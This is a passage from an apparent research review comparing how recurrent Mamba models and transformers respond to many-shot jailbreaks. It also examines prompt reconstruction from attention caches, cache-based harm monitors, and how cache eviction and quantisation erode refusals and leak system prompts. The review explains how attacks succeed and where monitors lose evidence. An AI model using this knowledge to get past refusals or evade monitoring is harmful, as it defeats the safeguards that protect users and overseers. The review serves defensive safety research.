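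Transformers may still use something closer to lookup when they are under attack. To explain the power law, Anil and colleagues analysed simplified models of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Two such mechanisms produced similar curves, but the researchers did not test whether real models use them. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that in four models, the share of attention it tracked fell as many-shot and other attacks became more effective. These findings do not show that the behaviour requires attention, though a purely recurrent model, which has no attention, would have to produce it by other means.

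### How well recurrent models learn from examples

The closest evidence on recurrent models comes from harmless tasks. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) compares Mamba and Mamba-2 with Pythia transformers of similar sizes, all trained on the same text. It measures how much each model's scores on five standard tests of commonsense and science questions improved when the model was given one, three or five examples instead of none.

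On average, examples raised Mamba's score by 38% as much as they raised Pythia's, and Mamba-2's by 82% as much. The largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion parameters, did not improve consistently as the number of examples grew.

The researchers then trained all three families in the same way on 242,000 examples of instructions and responses. Mamba's improvement rose to 81.5% of the improvement in the equally tuned Pythia models, and Mamba-2's to 132%. These percentages compare gains, not final scores, so a model that starts with a poor score has more room to improve. Even so, the result undermines any general claim that recurrent models are bad at learning from examples. An attacker normally faces a chat model, which has had this sort of training. But Halloran and colleagues never used more than five examples in the prompt, the same number that had no effect on Claude 2.0.

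Wang and colleagues used up to 32 examples in the prompt. They compared Mamba-1.4B and Mamba-2 1.3B with three transformers of about the same size and two hybrid models, Hymba and Zamba2. Hymba runs attention and Mamba side by side in each layer, while Zamba2 places an attention layer after every six Mamba-2 layers. Seventeen datasets tested recall of facts that a model may already know, and sixteen tested understanding of a passage, for instance by having the model classify its sentiment or decide whether it was hate speech.

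Most of the improvement came from the first eight examples, in both transformers and recurrent models, so a flat curve after that isn't evidence that a recurrent state is full. On tasks that required understanding a passage, Mamba-2 and Zamba2 gained very little from correct examples, while the original Mamba, Hymba and the transformers did better.

One of their tests resembles a jailbreak in that the examples contradict what the model learned in training. They consistently swapped the labels, so that hateful passages were labelled as something else, and checked whether the model adopted the new labelling. Every model did so to some extent, including the two that had gained little before. The transformers gained most as the number of examples rose. Very long prompts appear to strengthen this override in transformers, as Agarwal and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*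 that many examples can overcome biases from pretraining where a few do not.

A hybrid model's recurrent layers are unlikely to protect it. When Wang and colleagues added function vectors to the attention parts of Hymba and Zamba2, performance on the factual tasks improved markedly. Adding them to the recurrent parts barely helped, and it worsened performance on the passage tasks. If harmful patterns work the same way, an attack on these hybrids would act mainly through their attention layers.

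*Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which transformers learned a demanding lookup task that Mamba could not. Mamba also learned a task that transformers failed to learn, sparse parity, which is a rule about whether a few hidden positions contain an odd or even number of ones. So a model can be weak at lookup without being weak at learning rules, and many-shot jailbreaking seems to depend mostly on learning rules.

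### An illustration: an attack that levels off

Fading could still limit the attack if old examples lose their influence as new ones arrive. The following illustration uses invented numbers and describes no real model. Suppose that each example adds one unit of influence towards a harmful answer, and that every later example multiplies the old influence by a decay factor of 0.99. After $n$ examples the total is

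$$W_n = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^{\,n-1} = \frac{1 - 0.99^n}{0.01}.$$

Sixty-four examples then have a total weight of 47, and 256 have a total weight of 92. The total cannexceed 100, however many examples there are. We can see how this would affect an attack by replacing $n$ with $W_n$ in the earlier power law, with $C = 16$ and $\alpha = 0.5$.

| Examples | Weight after fading | Probability without fading | Probability with fading |
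|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 47 | 14% | 10% |
| 256 | 92 | 37% | 19% |
| 1,024 | 100 | 61% | 20% |

With up to 64 examples, the two curves would be hard to tell apart in a noisy experiment. Beyond 256, a longer prompt still helps the attacker a great deal unless old examples fade, which removes almost all of the gain.

A decay factor of 0.99 per example is high for an untrained Mamba. If an example has 100 tokens, the selection gate has to average about 0.0001 per token to produce that factor in the slowest-fading part of the state, where $A = -1$. At 0.001, the lowest of Mamba's starting values, each example would reduce the influence of earlier ones by almost a tenth, and the total weight could never exceed 10.5. Training can move the gates far from their starting values, but the calculation shows that the limit on total weight is sensitive to the average gate value,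 which nobody has measured during this attack.

Jiang and colleagues give a theoretical basis for the fading. They analysed a single Mamba layer trained to infer a linear rule from $N$ input-output pairs, each encoded as one token. The trained layer's prediction is a weighted sum over the examples, and the weights shrink geometrically the further back an example is. A transformer trained on the same problem weights all the examples about equally.

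Their theorem does not predict a weak learner, however, because the bound on the layer's error falls in proportion to $1/N$, as it does for the transformer. The researchers fixed the gate at $\ln 2 / N$ instead of letting the model learn it, so the decay depends on the prompt's length and the oldest example keeps about half the weight of the newest. A decay of 0.99 per example corresponds to a prompt of about 69 examples. If the gate suited 256 examples instead, those 256 would carry the combined weight of 185 undecayed examples, and the ceiling on total weight would be about 370. On this account, the curve would level off only when the attack grew much longer than the prompts the gates were set for.

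### Why learned gates may break the prediction

Real gates depend on the text, and the illustration assumes that they don't. In the simplest form of Mamba's update, $h_t = (1 - g_t)h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$, a constant gate produces geometric fading. But if the gate falls as the examples accumulate, with $g_t = 1/t$ for the $t$-th example, the rule becomes

$$h_t = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{t}\Big) h_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}\, x_t,$$

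which is the ordinary running average. The first example then counts exactly as much as the last, in a state that never grows.

For this to happen, the gate would need information about how many examples have gone by. Above the first layer, the vector that sets the gate already contains information about earlier text, so a deep model could in principle learn the schedule. The gates could also open briefly at the few words that reveal whether the assistant complied and stay almost shut for the rest of the answer. A 100-token example would then cause no more fading than a handful of tokens. The phone-book experiments of Yarden and colleagues are a reason for caution, since the signal that something was worth storing reached some layers' gates too late.

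*Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) offers a more general argument against levelling off. It treats the recurrent state as a belief about the process that generates the text, revised with each new observation. For a family of linear systems with random noise, it proves that a suitably trained model approaches the best possible prediction as the context grows, with an excess error proportional to $1/k$ after $k$ observations. In an attack, the belief would be something like "this assistant answers everything", and each example would strengthen it.

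The proof assumes that the networks setting the gates are flexible enough and that training finds the best possible solution. It also covers only a simplified recurrent layer processing sequences of numbers. It therefore shows what a selective state can do under good conditions, but doesn't establish how a chat model responds to 256 fake conversations.

Learned gates could equally make the attack weaker than it is in the illustration. If a chat model treats each question in the attack like the start of an unrelated document, its gates may discard most of the earlier text at that point. The attacker would then gain little more from hundreds of examples than from the last few.

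The transformer in the experiments of Chen and colleagues did not weigh all examples equally. One refusal after the question outweighed dozens or hundreds of harmful examples, while the same refusal at the start had almost no effect. A recurrent model might respond even more strongly to a late refusal, because the refusal would be the most recent input in its state, but no one seems to have tested this.

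A ceiling would not necessarily protect the model either. An attack that stops improving after 100 examples still succeeds if 50 are enough. Attackers can also make each example more effective. Anil and colleagues combined the examples with another jailbreaking technique and reached the same success rate with a shorter prompt. The weakening that Kim and colleagues observed with meaningless filler doesn't depend on remembering examples. In a recurrent model, filler might do further harm by making the model's memory of the developer's instructions fade, although this is conjecture.

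A purely recurrent model could help a monitor because early text can influence the answer only through the state, apart from the last few tokens, which the short convolution can reach directly. If hundreds of examples make the model comply, the state just before the final question must contain something that causes the compliance. That information is stored and used, in the sense defined earlier, even if none of the examples can be recovered. This doesn't establish whether a practical probe could read the information and distinguish it from what a long harmless conversation leaves in the state.

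### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published many-shot curve for a purely recurrent chat model, including Falcon-Mamba and the RWKV family, or for a hybrid such as Jamba, so the claim that a fixed-size state weakens the attack is only a hypothesis.

The matched models from the earlier comparison of memory sizes would suit the test. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) pairs Mamba-2.8B with Pythia-2.8B to study a different attack, and Mamba-2 2.7B, with its larger state, would be a useful third model. Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B have not been fine-tuned, so they have no trained refusals for an attack to overcome. Researchers would have to give all three models the same instruction and safety training, then confirm that they refuse about equally often when the prompt contains no examples. Halloran and colleagues have shown that one instruction-tuning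 recipe can work for all three model families.

The models' short context window of 2,048 tokens is a more awkward problem. It holds only 16 examples at the length implied by Ackerman and Panickssery's figures, about 125 tokens each, and the illustration predicts almost no difference with so few. The researchers could use very short examples, such as yes-or-no questions about personality, or train all the models further on longer text. They would then repeatedly double the number of examples and record the probability of a harmful answer and the share of answers a judge considers harmful.

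A leveling off in Mamba's curve would not establish fading, because in-context learning often levels off in transformers too. The researchers should also replace the oldest examples with neutral text while holding the total length and the number of recent examples constant. If the state no longer holds the old examples, the replacement will not change how often Mamba complies, while Pythia should comply less often. Keeping the length constant also ensures that the effect Kim and colleagues found is not mistaken for memory of the examples.

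A more direct check would be to add up the gate values after each example, calculate how much of the example's contribution survives in each part of the state, and compare this with its measured effect on the answer. The researchers should also run the models on harmless many-shot tasks of the same length. If Mamba resists the attack but learns harmless patterns just as badly, its resistance comes from learning poorly from examples, and better training could remove it.

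## What can be recovered from an attention cache

After a many-shot attack, a transformer's attention cache still holds separate entries for every token of every example, so it should be close to a complete record of the prompt. Privacy researchers have tested this by trying to reconstruct prompts from caches. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) considers an adversary who has a cache and the model's weights but not the text. This could happen in practice because cloud services usually leave caches unencrypted for speed. An operator running a monitor already has the text, but these reconstruction attacks are a good measure of how much of it the cache contains.

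### Turning entries back into tokens

An attention layer computes a token's value vector by multiplying the layer's input for that token, $x_i$, by a fixed weight matrix, so that $v_i = W_v x_i$. The key works the same way, apart from a rotation that depends on the token's position and is easy to undo. If the matrix is square and invertible, anyone with the weights can reverse the step:

$$x_i = W_v^{-1} v_i.$$

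In the first layer, $x_i$ comes directly from the token's embedding, so comparing it with the embeddings of the whole vocabulary reveals the token. In deeper layers, the same algebra returns a vector that contains information from earlier text and matches no embedding in the vocabulary.

Sharing keys and values between attention heads usually prevents this inversion even in the first layer, because the matrix then has fewer outputs than inputs and many inputs would produce the same value vector. But the first layer's input has only as many possibilities as the vocabulary has tokens, so an adversary could compute the value vector for every token in advance and look up the match.

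A similar table for a deeper layer would need a row for every possible preceding text. Luo and colleagues instead search from left to right:

1. Add a candidate token to the text recovered so far.
2. Run a local copy of the model to compute the cache entry that this candidate would produce.
3. Measure the distance between that entry and the stolen one.
4. Accept the candidate if its distance is unusually small, more than three standard deviations below the average for its batch. Otherwise, try the next.

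The search starts with the tokens that the model itself predicts are most likely. On the small model Llama-3.2-1B, it took about five seconds per prompt and layer.

Mistakes accumulate because a wrong token changes the context for every later comparison. If the correct token is the 64th candidate tested, false matches among the first 63 limit success to about 92% per token. At that rate, about 18% of 20-token passages would be recovered without an error. Calibrating the search avoids most of these mistakes by first running known text through the model to measure how the distances for correct and incorrect tokens differ.

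Luo and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 samples from real chatbot conversations. The table gives the attacks' BERTScores, which measure similarity in meaning. The score is 1 for identical texts and was below about 0.1 for unrelated ones.

| Model whose cache was attacked | Algebra, first layer | Simple search, middle layer | Calibrated search: first / middle / last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
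| LLaMA-7B | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.06 | 0.67 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 0.65 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, using the original's weights | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.89 / 0.26 / 0.76 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, using LLaMA-7B's weights | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 / 0.06 / 0.06 |

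The calibrated search recovered nearly everything from any of the three layers tested when it used the right weights. Llama-3.2-1B shares keys and values between heads, but its matrix still preserves enough information for the algebra to work. The search failed completely when it used the weights of a separately trained model of similar design and size. The cache is therefore a nearly complete record only for someone who can run the model that produced it or a close relative, as an operator always can.

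A cruder attack appends the instruction "Repeat the previous content" to the stolen cache and lets the model continue. It needs the entries from every layer and recovers the gist more often than the exact wording, with an average BERTScore of 0.58.

### Whether one vector determines the whole prompt

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger claim about standard transformers. The final vector at the last token is enough to identify the entire prompt, with probability one over the random weights from which training starts.

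In the proof, Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in. They rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different final vectors. They then show that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't move the weights into the probability-zero set.

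They also looked for collisions in trained models. Among 100,000 prompts, which make about five billion pairs, no two had the same final vector in any of the six models they highlight. They then took the ten prompts that were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and compared the results. Again, they found no match.

The theorem assumes that the model's numbers have unlimited precision. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which extends the result to a model's output probabilities, points out that real models have limited precision. The final vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, and each token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share one. Those prompts might all be gibberish,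 but the theorem can't guarantee that sensible prompts get distinct vectors. The attention cache doesn't have this limit because it grows with the prompt.

Even where the final vector identifies the prompt, nobody has an efficient way to recover the prompt from it. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm needs the vector at every position in some layer. With these vectors, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without an error, in 28 seconds on average. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a position-by-position search has to try at most a million candidates for such a prompt, while a search for the whole prompt at once would have to choose among about $10^{94}$. Separate vectors for each position therefore make the prompt readable, in the sense used earlier, even though the last vector alone may store it.

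### What separate entries give a monitor

An attention cache stores a separate entry for each token, so a monitor can locate the evidence within a prompt. *AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) computes a simple score for each token from the cached keys of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its "harm" direction is the difference between the average key over harmful prompts and the average key over harmless ones. Each token's score is the projection of its key onto that direction, averaged over the attention heads.

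A language model created the harmless set by rewriting each harmful prompt to keep its form but reverse its purpose. For example, a request for a script that exploits software flaws became a request for one that finds and fixes them. On 104 new prompts of each kind, the average score over a prompt's tokens separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.996. The signal was strongest in the middle of the network. On the validation prompts, AUROC was 0.815 at layer 4, 0.991 at layer 15 and 0.945 at layer 30.

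This is good evidence that a simple monitor can detect harmful intent from a cache, at least in prompts like those used to build the score. It is weaker evidence that the monitor can locate the harmful text, because the test averaged over whole prompts and didn't check whether the highest-scoring tokens were the harmful words. Above the first layer, a token's entry also reflects earlier text, so a high score can appear somewhat after the passage that caused it. If an innocent-looking passage becomes dangerous only because of something said later, its entries can't show this, and a monitor would have to find the evidence in later entries.

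A monitor could also apply a new probe just to the cache entries for one passage, for instance to check whether an apparent instruction was part of a quotation.

A monitor should also be able to count the examples in a many-shot attack. If the attack had 256 examples, the monitor could score the cache entries at the end of each answer and count how many look like compliance with a harmful request. If it recognised 80% of them, it would count about 205, which would still clearly indicate an attack. No one appears to have tested such a counter on a cache, and its errors might be correlated, so that it missed most of the examples in one attack and few in another.

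Another advantage of the cache is that it keeps the entries for the first question in the attack. No examples come before that question, so its entries are free of the effect that Chen, Zhang and colleagues found, in which accumulated examples make a harmful question look less harmful.

### When the cache is no longer complete

So far, "cache" has meant the full cache at its normal precision. Long prompts make this cache large, so engineers have developed ways to shrink it. The main ones are eviction, which deletes some tokens' entries, and quantisation, which keeps all the entries but stores each number with fewer bits. *Rethinking Key-Value Cache Compression Techniques for Large Language Model Serving* described such methods as not yet prevalent in production, but Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, now call quantisation a production default.

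An eviction policy determines which cache entries to keep. StreamingLLM, for example, keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. H2O keeps tokens that have received a lot of attention so far, and SnapKV uses the attention from the end of the prompt to choose among earlier tokens.

The choice of compression method can make a large difference. *Verify Before You Fetch* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B averaged 54.4 on five long-context question-answering tasks with the full cache. When the cache was compressed eightfold, the average was 4.0 with one method and 52.0 with another.

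Evicting cache entries can remove safety instructions. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, gave two models a system prompt containing ordinary instructions and an order not to reveal them. They compressed only the system prompt's entries, then asked the models to reveal the prompt. As compression increased, the models often kept following the ordinary instructions but ignored the order not to reveal them. The eviction policies had deleted more of the entries for that order than for the other instructions. At the highest compression levels, leakage fell again because the models had lost the text they would have leaked.

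### Eviction and jailbreaks: the AnchorKV experiments

Ni and Lao tested how eviction affects jailbreaks. They used FastKV, which lets every token take part in attention up to a chosen layer and passes only some of the tokens to the layers above. In their tests, they chose layer 15 and kept 25% of the tokens after it. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write fluent additions to harmful requests.

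FastKV raised the mean success rate over ten random seeds from 0.299 to 0.632 when Mistral-NeMo-Instruct wrote the attacks, but only from 0.440 to 0.506 when the Llama model wrote attacks against itself. Ni and Lao suggest that the attack's wording draws attention away from the harmful request, so FastKV drops the request's tokens and too little evidence remains in the upper layers to trigger a refusal.

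AnchorKV changes how FastKV ranks the tokens. If $a_t$ is a token's usual importance, based on attention, its new score is

$$\text{score}_t = a_t - \lambda\,\bar{a}\,h_t,$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average importance, $h_t$ is the amount by which the token's harm score exceeds a threshold, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes harmful-looking tokens *more* likely to be evicted. It exempts the first four tokens and the 30% that attention ranks highest, because deleting those could ruin the model's output.

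In a test with one random seed, a penalty of $\lambda = 10$ reduced the attack success rate from 68% to 13%, while average performance on ordinary long-context tasks fell from 47.6 to 46.6. But with $\lambda = 300$, attacks succeeded 78% of the time, more often than without any penalty.

These results are hard to reconcile with the explanation for FastKV's weakness. If the model complies because it has lost the harmful request, evicting more harmful-looking tokens should make it comply more often. The penalty may mostly remove the attack's own wording, but this is a guess.

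How Ni and Lao measured success is a bigger problem. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases, such as "I apologize". Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show how misleading this can be in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*. They gave Qwen2.5-3B harmful requests after 2,048 tokens of filler, then evicted about 70% of the cache. By a keyword check, refusals fell from 98.0% to 80.5%, but by a trained classifier they barely changed, from 99.0% to 99.5%. A human reader agreed with the classifier in 53 of the 56 cases where the two methods differed, so the model was usually still refusing, but in different words.

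Some of the rise from 0.299 to 0.632 may have the same cause. The two experiments used different attacks and eviction methods, so the size of the error is unknown. Eviction can also reduce real refusals. On another set of harmful requests, the refusal rate measured by the classifier in the Qwen experiment fell from 97.0% to 92.5%. Until someone rescores FastKV's answers with a good classifier, the doubling is better evidence that eviction changes how the model responds to attacks than that it makes the model give harmful help more often.

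### Storing entries with fewer bits

Quantisation rounds each number in the cache to one of a few permitted levels, at most 16 with four bits. If one scale covers a whole layer and the numbers range from −8 to 8, these levels are about one unit apart. Numbers between 0.1 and 0.4 then all round to the same level, so a channel (one coordinate of the key or value vectors) that varies only within that range loses all its variation. A few channels with very large values can therefore erase the information in many others.

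Engineers often check the damage from quantising a cache by measuring perplexity, which shows how well the model predicts ordinary text (lower is better). Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) also tested whether eleven models still refused harmful requests. When they quantised the cache of Mistral-7B to four bits, its perplexity rose by only 3%, but it complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had refused before. They judged the answers with a trained classifier rather than keywords, so the objection to the AnchorKV figures doesn't apply.

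The paper calls this an "alignment collapse", a strong term for losing about one refusal in seven. Qwen-2.5-7B did collapse, losing 90.3% of its refusals at four bits, but its perplexity had already risen drastically at six bits, so an operator would have noticed the damage. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.8% at four bits. Gemma-2-9B was still safe at three bits but lost 91.8% of its refusals at two. No single precision was safe for every model.

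Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou attribute the silent failures to refusal's dependence on a small number of directions in the model's internal vectors. Perplexity averages over everything the vectors represent, so it can miss damage to those directions. In eight of the nine main models, quantising the keys alone caused most or all of the damage. Modest changes often repaired it. Keeping Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits cut its loss from 90.3% to 1.9% and increased the quantised cache's memory use by 7%. Giving each group of 64 channels its own scale roughly halved Mistral's loss, to 7.3%.

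A cache may still contain recoverable text after it has become too damaged for the model to use. Luo and colleagues added random noise to caches as a privacy defence. In LLaMA-7B, the noise reduced the score on a reading-comprehension test from 0.646 to zero, yet the calibrated search still recovered the prompt from the last layer with a BERTScore of 0.99. Rounding errors from quantisation differ from random noise, so they might affect recovery differently.

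### Monitoring a compressed cache

None of these experiments ran a monitor on a compressed cache, so the consequences for monitoring are an inference. If the policy evicts a harmful passage, a monitor run afterwards can't read it, and a count of many-shot examples will be too low. Traces of the passage may survive in the cache entries of later tokens that attended to it before the eviction.

An attacker may also be able to influence which entries are dropped from the cache. Policies based on attention keep the entries the model attends to most, and an attack's wording can change which ones those are. AnchorKV would be a particular problem for a monitor that reads the cache late, because it penalises the entries that look most harmful.

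One remedy is to run the monitor before compression. AnchorKV already computes a harm score for every token it might evict, so an operator could store these scores, at one number per token, or use them to raise an alarm immediately. Another option is to leave one layer uncompressed, which in a 32-layer model takes about 3% of the full cache's memory. The reconstruction attacks suggest that one layer is enough to recover the text, though the operator would ideally choose a layer where harmful intent is also easy to detect.

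Quantising the cache makes the monitor's accuracy uncertain. A probe trained on full-precision keys might depend on small differences that rounding removes, and retraining it on quantised keys would help only if some of the signal remains. Operators could measure the effect by running the probe on the same attacks and harmless prompts before and after quantisation.

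## How much of a prompt's text survives in a recurrent state

The search that recovered prompts from attention caches checks one token at a time, but a recurrent model's final state allows only one check, after the whole text. The same search should work if an operator had saved the state after every token, since each state follows from the previous one and the new token. Evidence about how much text survives in the final state alone comes from a theoretical limit, a decoder trained to reconstruct text, and tests of what models can recall themselves.

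### The limit on copying

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that a model with a fixed-size state cannot copy arbitrarily long text. Once the model has read the prompt, its output depends only on its weights, which are the same for every prompt, and its state. If the state can take $|\mathcal S|$ different values and the model always picks the most likely token, it can produce at most $|\mathcal S|$ different copies. With a vocabulary of $D$ tokens there are $D^L$ strings of length $L$. If all of them are equally likely, then

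$$P(\text{wrong copy}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{|\mathcal S|}{D^L}.$$

A recurrent model that has to copy a string of $L$ symbols from an alphabet of $D$ fails more than half the time if its state has fewer than $L \log_2 D - 1$ bits. For example, a 10-bit state has 1,024 possible values, enough to distinguish all 676 two-letter strings, but a model with that state can copy at most 6% of the 17,576 three-letter strings.

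Mamba-2.8B's state has room for about five million tokens, so its capacity doesn't explain failures on shorter prompts. Jelassi and colleagues note that a model may not learn to use the capacity it has.

They also tested pretrained models by showing them two copies of a passage and the first word of a third. The smallest Pythia transformer, with 410 million parameters, continued the copy far more accurately than Mamba-2.8B. When the researchers shuffled the words, which made the passages harder to compress, Mamba-2.8B copied no 300-token passage correctly. But one wrong token counted as a failure, so a model that got each token right 99% of the time, independently, would copy only 5% of such passages. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the text the state had lost.

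### Reconstructing text from Mamba's state

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) found that a passage's text partly survives in Mamba's state. An auto-encoder consists of an encoder that compresses an input and a decoder that learns to reproduce it. Their encoder, a pretrained Mamba with frozen weights, read a passage of 4 to 256 tokens. They used its final state and its short convolution's buffer of recent inputs as the starting state of the decoder, a second Mamba trained to reproduce the passage. They trained a separate decoder for each passage length, using text from Mamba's training data.

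The reconstructions were scored by ROUGE F1, which measures overlap with the original text and is 100 for a perfect match. The smallest model, with 130 million parameters, scored 98.6 on passages of 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 tokens and 66.6 at 256. Larger models generally did better on long passages.

The small model's state has 24 layers, each with 1,536 channels of 16 numbers. That makes 589,824 numbers, or 9.4 million bits at 16 bits per number. A passage of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 needs about 4,000 bits. The state could in principle hold more than 2,300 such passages, so lack of space can't explain the loss of text.

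Some kinds of text survived much better than others. In 256-token passages of news, the small model's reconstructions omitted 50.8% of number tokens and 35.8% of the tokens in names of organisations. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the figures were 22.7% and 12.3%. The table gives the small model's scores for other kinds of text of the same length.

| Material | ROUGE F1 |
|---|---|
| General web text | 69.7 |
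| Tweets in Standard American English | 65.3 |
| Equivalent tweets in African American Vernacular English | 59.7 |
| Mathematics problems | 41.6 |
| Random numbers | 0.5 |

Text that was hard for the model to predict generally lost more tokens. Individual number tokens are also rare, each appearing about 14 times on average in a sample of the training data, compared with about 16,000 times for determiners such as "the". Mamba may learn to store common words better, but a decoder can also guess many of them from the surrounding grammar. Hossain and colleagues don't report a control decoder that would show how much is guesswork.

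The study reports that tokens at the beginning of a passage were omitted up to six times as often as those at the end, but according to the caption of the accompanying plot, later positions have more errors. The two statements may be based on different counts, since a decoder that writes from left to right tends to accumulate errors. Fading would cause greater loss of early tokens, but this study is weak evidence for fading.

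Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may come from the decoder rather than the state. They consider this a minor problem because their results agree with earlier work on passage length and model size. That agreement doesn't rule out decoder errors, because longer passages are also harder to decode and each larger encoder came with a larger decoder. At 64 and 256 tokens, the 790-million-parameter model outperformed the 1.4-billion-parameter one despite its smaller state, which suggests that the decoder matters.

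A test with repeated tokens supports the same conclusion. When the small model read one token repeated many times, the decoder nearly always identified the token. But for passages longer than four tokens, it typically kept repeating the token until it reached the 300-token limit. Hossain and colleagues interpret this as a loss of the count. However, each decoder had trained on passages of a single length, so it could have learned where to stop without any count from the state. The decoder more likely failed because the input was unusual, which may also have happened with the random numbers. The test is therefore weak evidence that a state cannot track the number of examples in a many-shot attack.

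The reconstruction scores can therefore understate or overstate what the state contains, since decoder errors lower them and lucky guesses raise them. They were also measured on short passages read into an empty state. In the middle of a 100,000-token prompt, the same passage would share the state with the rest of the prompt, and no one appears to have measured how much of it would survive.

### A state that retains too much

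Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Stuffed Mamba* that Mamba-2 fails on long prompts because it never learned to forget. They hid a five-digit passkey in filler text and asked for it at the end. All but the smallest model recalled it almost perfectly within about 8,000 tokens, the reported length of the training texts. Beyond 16,000 tokens, recall was poor or zero, even when the passkey was near the end. Fading alone would not cause this, since it affects recent tokens least.

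Their explanation is interference. Mamba-2's output, as shown earlier, is a weighted sum over all past tokens. If the current query matches the key of token $i$ exactly, the sum splits into two parts:

$$y_t = \underbrace{s_{i,t}\,(k_i \cdot k_i)\, v_i}_{\text{wanted content}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} s_{j,t}\,(k_j \cdot k_i)\, v_j}_{\text{interference}}.$$

The interference vanishes if all the other keys are perpendicular to $k_i$. But Mamba-2's keys have 128 coordinates, so at most 128 of them can be mutually perpendicular. Over thousands of tokens, interference can outweigh the wanted content unless decay shrinks the old entries.

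In one layer that Chen and colleagues examined, three of eight heads retained more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. The researchers then made the model forget faster by multiplying its decay factors by 0.9999 at every token, enough to halve old content in about 7,000 tokens, and by writing new content at 75% strength. Without retraining, the model predicted long texts better but short texts somewhat worse.

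On this account, a model doesn't learn to forget if its training texts never overfill its state. Models with larger states should then need longer training texts to learn forgetting, and the minimum length at which forgetting emerged did grow linearly with state size. After further training on long texts, a model with 370 million parameters recalled passkeys almost perfectly from 256,000 tokens. The filler text around the passkeys was repetitive, so the state had little else to store.

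Overload of this kind doesn't explain the losses in the auto-encoder study, where the passages were far shorter than Mamba's training texts.

### Relevance that reaches the gates too late

Yarden and colleagues' explanation applies to shorter prompts. Their phone-book test gives the name to look up first, followed by entries with random ten-digit numbers. They mostly used 150 entries for a model from Nvidia and 400 for Codestral Mamba, a coding model from Mistral AI. If each entry takes about 17 tokens, 150 entries take about 2,500, well within the Nvidia model's training length of 4,096.

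Putting the word "target" in front of the wanted entry more than doubled the Nvidia model's accuracy on long lists. To test whether this marker worked through the gates, Yarden and colleagues ran each prompt with and without it and swapped the two runs' gate values at only the ten digits of the wanted number. Using gate values from the marked prompt raised accuracy on the unmarked prompt almost to the marked level. The reverse swap reduced accuracy on the marked prompt to the unmarked level.

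They also checked whether the phone number was missing from the state or just hard for the model to read out. They replaced each phone number with one of 20 professions, then trained a linear probe for each layer on the full state of more than a million values. When the entry had a marker, the probes identified the profession better and from earlier layers. So when the model failed, the information was usually harder for a probe to recover too, which suggests that the main problem was writing it to the state.

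This happens because the signal that identifies the wanted entry appears later without the marker. With the marker, a probe on the residual stream could tell the wanted entry from the others after one or two layers. Without it, the probe's performance levelled off only after nearly ten. The gates took several more layers to reflect the difference. When the researchers copied gates from the marked run into more and more layers, most of the gain came from the early and middle layers, including some where the unmarked gates did not yet adequately reflect relevance.

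This limit appears to be avoidable without changing the design. Jelassi and colleagues trained a small Mamba specifically to look up items in strings of up to 30 tokens. It also worked perfectly on longer strings when the key came first, but did poorly on them when the key came last. Ordinary language training may give a model too little practice at selecting what to store.

The two explanations are compatible, because Chen and colleagues studied prompts longer than the training texts, while the phone-book failures occur within that length. In *LAMB*, a third group, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), attributes the failures to fading. They tested Mamba-2 1.3B on RULER, a set of long-context tests, with prompts of 16,000 tokens, and it scored 0.27% on average. They then added a filter that estimates which earlier tokens matter most to the last 32 tokens of the prompt. In the parts of the state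 that carry long-range information, the filter closes the gates for the other earlier tokens. The average rose to 34%, and accuracy on the simplest test rose from 0% to 99%.

Closing the gates prevents old content from fading, but it also keeps irrelevant tokens out of the state, so the improvement fits either explanation of the long-prompt failures. The improvement also doesn't show that the original state contained the answers, because the filter changes what the model writes to the state.

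### What retrieval tests measure

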